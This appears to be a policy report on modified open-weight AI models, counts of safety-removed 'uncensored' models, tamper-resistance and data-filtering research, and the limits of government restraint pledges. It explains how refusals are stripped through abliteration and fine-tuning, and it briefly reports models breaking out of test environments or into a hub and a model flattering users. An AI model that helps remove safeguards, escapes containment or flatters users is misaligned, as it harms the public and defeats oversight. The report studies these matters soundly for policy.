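# Modified copies of open-weight AI models and the reach of government restraint pledges

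## What is a derivative model, and why would a restraint pledge need to cover it?

A derivative model is an AI model that someone has made by altering, merging or further training a model that another developer released. The original is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Those who alter it, called modifiers, range from companies and university groups to hobbyists. Governments and AI companies have begun to make restraint pledges, which are promises to limit the AI capabilities they will build, release or use. The value of a pledge depends partly on what happens to a model after it leaves the control of whoever made the pledge.

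### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A large language model has billions of them. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text a fragment at a time. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. They are also expensive to produce. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

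Developers can keep those files private, release them, or do something in between. A company that keeps them private runs the model on its own servers, and the public uses it through a chatbot or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Some companies let customers customise a model this way while the weights stay on company machines. With an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer distributes the files themselves. People often loosely call these releases "open source", though most of the developers withhold their training data and training code. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper that some companies let users take home, while others control every interaction users have with it.

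According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its own AI model can monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect unusual activity, cut off an account, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

The developer also cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone who used the service. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published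 a corrected version and hoped that people switched. Deleting a model's download page is a significant barrier to casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who saved the files can still run them or post them elsewhere.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other firms and industry bodies urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights. They conceded that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).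 But they argued that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers' and that reliance on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They also expected a wide community of researchers to develop better safeguards, though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the opposite at least as likely, CBS News reported.

### How a released model becomes a derivative

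Hugging Face, a US company, runs the largest model hub, a site that hosts models for download. It invites uploaders to name the model theirs is based on, and its *Model Cards* documentation lists four relationships: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version.

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data. The modifier supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, such as medical notes paired with good summaries, and the training software slightly adjusts the existing weights to fit them. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did because the model already handles language.

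An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original files unchanged. The modifier trains a small set of extra numbers, and the software adds their effect to the base weights when the model runs. In LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, the correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights is the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000. Together these hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16 million in the full grid. The modifier can share the adapter as a small separate file, and anyone who has the base model can attach it.

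The simplest form of merging requires no training. The modifier averages the weights of two or more models of the same design, number by number, and the result inherits something from each. The parent models may come from different modifiers in different countries.

A compressed, or quantised, copy of a model stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. People who republish models in this form without changing how the models behave are redistributors. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages the practice to help users with limited computing power.

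People often modify models that have already been modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 models descended from a single IBM language model. Of the eighteen made directly from it, five were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed copies.

In safety training, the original developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal and rewarding it for declining. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a modifier who can change the weights can change it too, either through further training or through abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. The result is a safety-removed model, which its makers usually advertise as "uncensored". Developers can also ship filters that screen questions and answers from outside the model, but as Casper and colleagues point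 out, anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off.

Most modifications adapt models for ordinary tasks, such as writing code, translating, drafting legal documents and taking medical notes, or for minority languages that large developers neglect. When CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label for some safety-removed models, it found more than 8,000 models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted over 2 million models on the site. The comparison is crude, because many safety-removed models go by other names and the larger figure includes originals, but the gap is very wide.

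Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's investigators used a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Someone who modifies a model may also weaken its safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training. A rule based on the modifier's intentions would miss those cases.

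### One model in five countries

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company trains a model called Heron, with 30 billion weights, gives it safety training and publishes it. A hobbyist in Poland who writes crime fiction grows tired of its refusals, alters it so that it stops refusing, and uploads the result to a hub owned by a US company. A redistributor in Brazil who makes compressed copies of popular models shrinks her version to 15 gigabytes and posts it on the same hub under his own account. A user in Indonesia downloads the compressed file, disconnects from the internet and runs the model on a laptop.

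| Step | Who has control, and over what | What that party cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Release (China) | The company decides what Heron learns, which safeguards it gets and whether to publish | Any copy that someone has downloaded |
| Alteration (Poland) | The hobbyist decides how to change her copy and whether to share it | Copies that others make of her version |
| Compression (Brazil) | The redistributor decides which models to repost and how to describe them | Files that users have already saved |
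| Hosting (United States) | The hub can label, restrict or delete both uploads | Private machines and rival sites |
| Offline use (Indonesia) | The user decides everything about this copy | Copies held by other people |

If the hobbyist deletes her upload, the Brazilian version stays up. If the hub deletes both, the model on the laptop in Indonesia still works. The Chinese company may never learn that any of this happened, particularly if the hobbyist leaves Heron's name off her upload. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face specify a parent, so such an omission would be unremarkable. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models commonly pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, and that this makes responsibility for harm harder to establish.

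The Indonesian user needed no particular skill. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a released model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that what these groups pass to one another matters more than what any of them can do alone. Once one capable person has removed the safeguards, everyone else only has to download the modified model.

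Size limits this to some degree. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others require specialised hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among actors with money and expertise. Heron is one of the smaller models. A model thirty times its size would have fewer people modifying it and hardly any running it on laptops, but the original company would be no more able to recall it.

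### What a restraint pledge is, and who stands behind it

A restraint pledge is a commitment by a government or company not to build, release or use certain AI capabilities, or to do so only with safeguards. Most existing pledges are not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. President Trump described it as morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. There is even less in place between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it would not restrict what either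 side can do. It was not yet operational in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

A government can back a pledge by instructing its ministries, armed forces and laboratories, and their contractors, and by disciplining those who disobey. It can also back a pledge by binding private persons through legislation and penalties. The value of the pledge then depends on whom the law reaches and how well the authorities enforce it.

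The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, built this distinction into Article 3 of its convention on AI. States that join must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, they must address the risks in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. The European Commission (2025) interprets the second duty as letting each state choose between applying the convention's obligations to private actors and taking other appropriate measures. So even a treaty that expressly covers private conduct gives states more leeway over that conduct than over their own.

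Suppose China's government promised that none of its agencies would build or use a model willing to help with some dangerous task. It could keep that promise while the altered Heron gave that help in Indonesia. If it also regulated the Chinese company, the rule would apply before the model was published and would not cover the later alteration. The hobbyist is subject first to Polish and EU law, the redistributor to Brazilian law, the hub to American law and the user to Indonesian law. A promise to keep the capability itself out of circulation would require cooperation from all five jurisdictions, and from any other country where somebody could repeat the hobbyist's work.

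### Nobody has promised anything for the modifiers

No government has publicly made a pledge on behalf of people who modify models. The closest is a July 2026 statement in which the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, including the United States and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", as quoted in The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase describes how developers should build a model, and a joint statement by governments places no duty on a hobbyist in any case. A year earlier, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is also unclear who should be held responsible for a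 model that someone has modified for harmful purposes.

Modifiers would be harder to include in a pledge than six companies that can each send an executive to the White House. Many are individuals with no organization that could sign for them, and many go by an online handle. In the year to August 2025, users with no listed affiliation accounted for about a third of Hugging Face downloads of newly created models of all kinds, a larger share than developers in either China or the United States, according to Longpre and colleagues. To cover such people, a government has to reach them through domestic law in each country where they live, or intervene at a point in the chain where fewer parties hold the model.

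## How many modified models are there, and who makes them?

The size of that task depends on how many modifiers there are and how much of the work a few of them do. Hugging Face publishes figures for the models on its site. Three groups of researchers have also tried to count the safety-removed models there. Their totals range from about 8,600 to about 12,400, though they counted slightly different things.

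### The whole population

In late November 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn review. Hugging Face reported in its spring review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), that about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

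Nobody knows how many of the 3 million are derivatives, because most uploaders do not name a parent model. Among those who do, the most popular parent is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama family, which puts Llama at about 32,000. By the end of November Qwen had passed 170,000, a little under 6 per cent of all the models on the site. Llama's August total would be about 1 per cent.

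Counts of modified models depend heavily on the method. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), about twice Hugging Face's count for that month.

The parentage of new models is a better guide to what modifiers choose now. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and sorted each month's new derivatives by the developer of the parent, leaving out compressed copies and anything with five or fewer downloads. In January 2024 European parents, mainly those of the French company Mistral, had 58 per cent of new derivatives and Qwen had 1 per cent. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. By February 2026 Qwen had 69 per cent, Meta 11 per cent and all of Europe 4 per cent. Qwen took the lead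 in the accumulated total later, in mid-2025 according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

Far fewer modified models are based on DeepSeek's models than on Qwen. Lambert and Brand list DeepSeek with Meta, Google and Mistral among the developers whose models are the basis for most of the modified models not based on Qwen. Size may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop, while several Qwen models fit on one.

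In about two years, the country whose language models were most often modified changed from France to the United States and then to China. A US rule on what American developers release would have covered the base models of at least 44 per cent of new derivatives in August 2024, and about a quarter by February 2026.

Modifiers are harder to trace to a country than the developers of the parent models. Longpre and colleagues tracked downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Models from online or international groups with no home country accounted for 24 per cent of these downloads, and models from unaffiliated users accounted for a third. The most downloaded publisher, with 16 per cent, was a community account that repackages other developers' models for a desktop program. DeepSeek had 10 per cent and Qwen 5 per cent.

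### The 10a Labs census

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), gives the most detailed count of models with their safeguards removed. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a Hugging Face page and its files, and it usually holds one model.

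The researchers then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, classify the candidates. They discarded the 30 per cent it labelled false positives, leaving 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were originals, meaning models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed or weakened. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, 547 were merges, and 178 were datasets that the classifier labelled malicious. Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models at about that time, so the collection amounts to roughly 0.6 per cent of the site.

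The sorting is the weakest part of the method because 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels against human judgement. Nobody knows how many of the 12,360 are mistakes or how many real cases the classifier rejected. A keyword search also misses any model whose maker did not advertise the change. The census does not cover Alibaba's hub ModelScope, the Chinese code-sharing site Gitee, private repositories or direct file transfers. The true number of safety-removed models in circulation is probably higher.

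### A thousand producers and three large redistributors

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals in the census. Of these, 61 per cent published only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the originals. The number of accounts only approximates the number of people, because a team can share an account and one person can open several.

Redistributors, who make compressed copies of modified models, are mostly a different group from the producers who modify them. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of producers also redistributed. The researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take whatever producers have made public, and some fulfil requests from users.

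Redistribution is also far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. The largest, which alone published 36 per cent, describes itself as a team and runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. Another converts models in bulk with little regard to content, and only 364 of the more than 26,000 models it has published are safety-removed copies.

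Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varied widely. Other accounts made around 1,800 copies from one prolific producer's 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Redistributors are the smallest group in the chain. A government would gain much less from pursuing the producers, most of whom published only one model.

Production accelerated after November 2025, when an automated tool reduced the work of modifying a model to a single command. Until then, a producer needed a working knowledge of how language models are built. Output rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the following four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to the 1,055 in the final count. The tool's users were also more likely to publish again. Just under half of them published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per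 cent of those who used fine-tuning.

Much of this increase came from the tool, though probably not all of it. The tool was used to make 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that proportion held for the whole period after its release, people still made about 155 models a month by other methods, well above the earlier average of 89. However, that average covers nearly two years in which the hub as a whole was growing fast, so the rate just before the tool's release may have been higher.

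*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, also shows growth. It put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

### Chinese and Western parents

In the census, 57 per cent of modified models derive from Western parent models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30 per cent of the total. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent.

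The figures do not support the idea that people who want a model without safeguards seek out Chinese ones. In Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models were the parents of 70 per cent of all new derivatives in February 2026, so modifiers who remove safeguards seem to use Chinese parents somewhat less than modifiers in general do. The comparison is rough, because the 10a Labs figures include compressed copies and Lambert and Brand's exclude them. But 10a Labs also attributes the rise to availability. One of the most prolific producers took 61 per cent of its parent models from Chinese families, while two others took 83 and 69 per cent of theirs from Western ones.

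The base model used does not indicate where the person who modified it lives. 10a Labs did not try to identify the people behind the accounts, so the census cannot show how many producers live in China, the United States or the EU.

### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies reached different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching names, tags and descriptions for markers such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". The markers also included "roleplay", so the count will include some models built for interactive fiction whose safeguards are intact. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and found that they complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones did, but 20 models are too few to establish that the other 8,588 behave the same way.

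More than half of the 8,608 modified models came in a file format designed for home computers. Many are therefore probably compressed copies, and the number of separate removals must be much smaller. Sokhansanj also published in October 2025, just before the automated tool appeared.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) arrived at a total of 11,598 uncensored models by tracing how models and datasets derive from one another. They mapped these links for 17,104 language models and the datasets behind them. They then labelled 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, along with 171 datasets, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their links. The program could classify a model as uncensored if someone had fine-tuned it on a dataset of harmful answers, even if the model's description didn't mention this.

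The team checked 84 of these at random and found that all were uncensored, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 4 per cent. This count is better validated than the other two, though the check does not show how many uncensored models the program missed. The graph also covered only a fraction of the language models on Hugging Face, which the team put at roughly 700,000 in June 2024.

The larger difference is that Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had any. Their total therefore includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without moderation and which people have downloaded more than 19 million times. That model is an original release, not a modified copy, and only Mistral could have made it safer before publication.

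| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,360 repositories, including 3,471 originals | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models |
| What qualifies | Deliberate removal of safeguards, copies of the result, and related datasets | A marker in the name, tags or description | Absence of safeguards, whatever the cause |
| How the researchers found them | Keywords and known producers, then sorting by GPT-5 | Keywords, then fixed rules to select language models | Inference from links to known models and datasets |
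| Human check | None | Tests of 20 modified models | Random check of 84 models |

Adding the three totals together would very likely count the most popular models three times. The 3,471 originals and the 1,055 accounts behind them are the most useful numbers for estimating how many people a pledge would have to reach. Both come from Hugging Face alone. Sokhansanj considers the alternative sites far less widely used, which would make this a modest gap. But Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms, so a count from one site is a poor measure of how many copies exist.

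### Why people remove safeguards

Evidence on motives is thin, and researchers have to work from public statements, product pages and published code.

Some people who modify models object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. According to WXXI News, the developer of the automated tool told NPR that this "creates a stifling intellectual climate" and compared AI to a search engine that criminals and everyone else can use. He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power would become permanent. Others want models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

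People also modify models to remove political censorship, and the modifier may be an established company. In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A modifier can remove refusals of this kind and leave the ones about weapons in place. A law against removing "safeguards" would therefore have to specify which refusals count, and the Chinese and American governments would probably choose different ones.

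Security work is another reason people want models without safeguards. The head of Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, told NPR that such models help catch criminals and study cyberattacks. A researcher at an American counterterrorism centre said police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot.

Adult fiction and sexual role-play are among the most common uses. 10a Labs found 92 public software projects for these purposes, most of them small and little known, but some businesses in this market are larger. Lin and colleagues describe a companion service that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. They also found people using uncensored models for role-play that sexualises children, so the category includes both lawful fiction and serious crime.

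A company can commission a modified model instead of making one itself. Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to produce a version of a 24-billion-weight Mistral model that would seldom refuse requests. Venice.ai says the resulting model refuses 2.2 per cent of the time.

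Volunteers then posted 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model, as they would with any hobbyist's work. 10a Labs found 77 public software projects that use either that model or Venice.ai's paid service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. A pledge that bound companies and exempted hobbyists would be hard to apply here, because the company paid for the removal, an independent modifier carried it out, and volunteers distributed the result.

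### What the applications suggest about crime

Published software offers some evidence of what people do with safety-removed models. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. Some developers of the document tools may simply want a model that does not stop partway through a file because it contains an alarming word.

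The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or that their content specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous, meaning that the same functions could serve lawful or harmful ends, which is also true of much ordinary software.

The 25 per cent figure describes public code projects, so it doesn't measure the proportion of modifiers or users who are criminals. Fraudsters have good reason to keep their software off GitHub, and a novelist who runs a model at home has no software to publish. Many of the projects may also have hardly any users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or around seven each.

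The more direct evidence of criminal interest is mostly anecdotal. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build their own substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. WXXI News cites a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Neither source shows how much such users gained from the models.

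The applications also rely on far fewer models than the census counted. Thirty per cent of them use models from the Dolphin family, chiefly because Ollama, a registry and program for running models at home, offers it by default. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama's development. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to application developers than the number of safety-removed models available.

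## What can a model do once its safeguards are removed?

How dangerous a model is without its safeguards depends on its willingness and its ability to help with harmful requests. Willingness here means only how often the model answers instead of refusing, and ability means whether its answers are good enough to act on.

Safety training mostly changes which requests a language model refuses. The model acquires most of its knowledge earlier, in pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of fragments of text. Casper and colleagues point out that this knowledge is hard to remove. Much of what the model has learned about dangerous subjects therefore remains after safety training, and anyone who removes the refusals makes it accessible.

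Suppose someone asks the hypothetical Heron model for help making a nerve agent. The original refuses, but the Polish hobbyist's version attempts an answer. Removing the refusal taught the model no chemistry, so the answer may be useful only if Heron's training data covered the subject properly. Otherwise, the model will probably write something fluent but wrong, and a user who knows no chemistry may not notice.

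Further training can also add ability. Casper and colleagues mention open-weight models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This is harder than removing refusals because the modifier has to find or write good training examples. Someone who can tell good malware from bad, for example, probably needs the model's help less than most people do.

Removing a model's safeguards is enough for some kinds of harm, because any modern language model is already able to write a threatening message, a false news story or a sexual story about a child. Making a chemical weapon also requires correct technical knowledge, as well as materials and practical skill that no model supplies. Hacking falls between the two, because a model can do much of the work itself if someone connects it to the right software.

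### Tests of willingness

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models with requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions and help in evading regulations, among other things. In the published version of the paper, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests and modified ones with 80.0 per cent. Modification thus eliminated about three-quarters of refusals. An earlier preprint gives somewhat different figures.

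The size of the model had no effect on how well the modification worked. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. But a compliance rate measures how often a model answers, not how often its answers are correct. Larger models generally know more, so two models with the same compliance rate can differ greatly in how much help they give.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, published in The Irish Times, describes a less formal test that the *Financial Times* and the AI safety company Alice ran in May 2026. The *Financial Times* used the automated tool that has been popular since late 2025 to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss.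 A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room, and wrote code for stealing credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse.

Some of these answers are more alarming than others. Reference books give the toxicity of ricin, so that answer is evidence that the model has stopped refusing, but hardly evidence of a new capability. The code might or might not work. The stories did not have to be accurate to be harmful.

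The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures are his own claims. The 3,500 figure is hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs census, which implies roughly 800 originals made with the tool by early March 2026, unless he counted copies or production rose sharply in the spring. The 90-minute figure, if accurate, matters most for anyone designing a pledge, because it would leave a developer almost no time to notice a problem and respond.

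Google did not dispute the general finding. It called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluated its models rigorously before launch.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Most of the evidence that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals comes from models that researchers fine-tuned for their own experiments. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead examined models that other people had already published.

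Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese national research institute, compared public fine-tunes of a small Llama model with Meta's safety-trained version. Four fine-tunes, for coding, security work and operating other software, scored 1 to 6 points lower than Meta's version on safety tests using harmful requests, while another scored 6 points higher. Fine-tunes of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety.

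The average loss reported for Llama, 4.9 points, is a poor measure of accidental damage because it includes a version from before Meta's safety training, which scored 17 points lower, and a deliberately abliterated one. Oddly, the abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, less than the coding model did. Either the abliteration worked badly or these tests are not very sensitive in a model with about a billion weights. The study supports only the conclusion that harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals a little.

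This kind of damage can also be repaired. Han and Takahashi made a small add-on from the safety-trained Llama model and attached it to the fine-tunes, which raised their safety scores by about 8.5 points on average. A company that wants its customer-service model to keep refusing dangerous requests could use something similar. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair would withstand someone trying to undo it, and someone who removed the refusals on purpose would have no reason to install it.

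### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers try to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer simulates the changes that a modifier might make and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive them. This does not remove the model's ability to carry out the requests it refuses. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make the work too laborious for most people.

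In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. They could make every model, including the five defended versions, give harmful answers while it kept most of its general ability.

The finding describes the worst-case result that specialists obtained after many attempts on each model. A casual modifier would often be less successful, but that is little reassurance because they can download a specialist's version instead.

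A better reason for caution about the result is that the scoring system rewards compliant, specific and convincing answers, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues partly dealt with this by counting an alteration as successful only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some altered models looked more harmful but had lost so much competence that they might have been of little practical use.

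Researchers who invent these defences have tended to report much better results than outsiders can reproduce. According to Hossain and colleagues, they often claim in published papers that a defence withstands at least ten times as much hostile training as independent testers find the best ones can. A developer's own statement that its model resists tampering is therefore weak evidence, and a government that wanted to rely on such statements would need its own testers to check them.

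### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to limit what a model is able to do by screening documents before pretraining and discarding those on subjects such as enhancing dangerous viruses. If this works, someone who later removes the model's refusals gets a model that will discuss the subject but knows little about it. They would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which requires data and expertise that most people do not have.

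The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Casper and colleagues are not neutral, since O'Brien is an author of both papers, but they also describe the method's drawbacks. The filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

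Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues conclude that it does not give the same lasting protection for narrower scientific topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to refuse. This is plausible because a model can learn to be rude from almost any large collection of human writing. Nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering, or whether a model can work out dangerous information from the harmless documents that remain.

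Filtering also does not prevent a user from giving the model the missing information. Someone who has a relevant scientific paper can paste it into the conversation and ask for an explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied this way. Filtering therefore hinders a beginner more than an expert, who knows which papers to look for.

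OpenAI filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own study, report that the filtering appears to have been ineffective. They suggest that the details of the filter may matter a great deal. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much they spent removing it, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the filtering was.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection in The Irish Times, that a model that has never seen dangerous material might fail to recognise when someone is using it maliciously. This matters most for a model that still refuses harmful requests. Once someone has removed those refusals, recognising a malicious request no longer prevents misuse, and the only safeguard left is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge.

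Filtering is hardest to apply to hacking, because defenders need to know how attacks work. Some Chinese developers are nevertheless trying to reduce their models' hacking ability. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent had cut the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot AI had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one. The developers' assurances do not establish whether a skilled modifier could train the missing ability back into these models, which is the question that matters for a pledge.

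### Looking for the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled modifier could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The best versions were still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

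This test is much more informative than checking whether the released model refuses. It assumes the refusals are already gone and measures what the model can do without them, which is what a modifier in another country will have to work with. It also covers skills that someone might add. With its staff and computers, OpenAI is probably better at modifying the model than nearly anyone who would try it for a criminal purpose, so the result is a reasonable upper estimate of what modifiers could have done at the time.

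OpenAI assessed its own product, and it did so by comparing gpt-oss with other models. A finding that gpt-oss adds little to existing models does not show that existing models are harmless. Each developer could truthfully report that its release was only slightly better than the last one, and after ten releases the public would have a model far more capable than any single assessment had considered. The comparison with o3 partly avoids this problem because OpenAI had judged o3 against a fixed threshold, although OpenAI set that threshold itself.

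Government testers have also examined Chinese open-weight models as their developers released them. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common prompting method for getting past models' refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. It did not attack other companies' websites, but researchers said the test showed that the model lacked cybersecurity controls.

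A criminal has little reason to alter the weights of a model whose refusals are this easy to bypass. Modification makes the biggest difference to models with the most thorough safety training.

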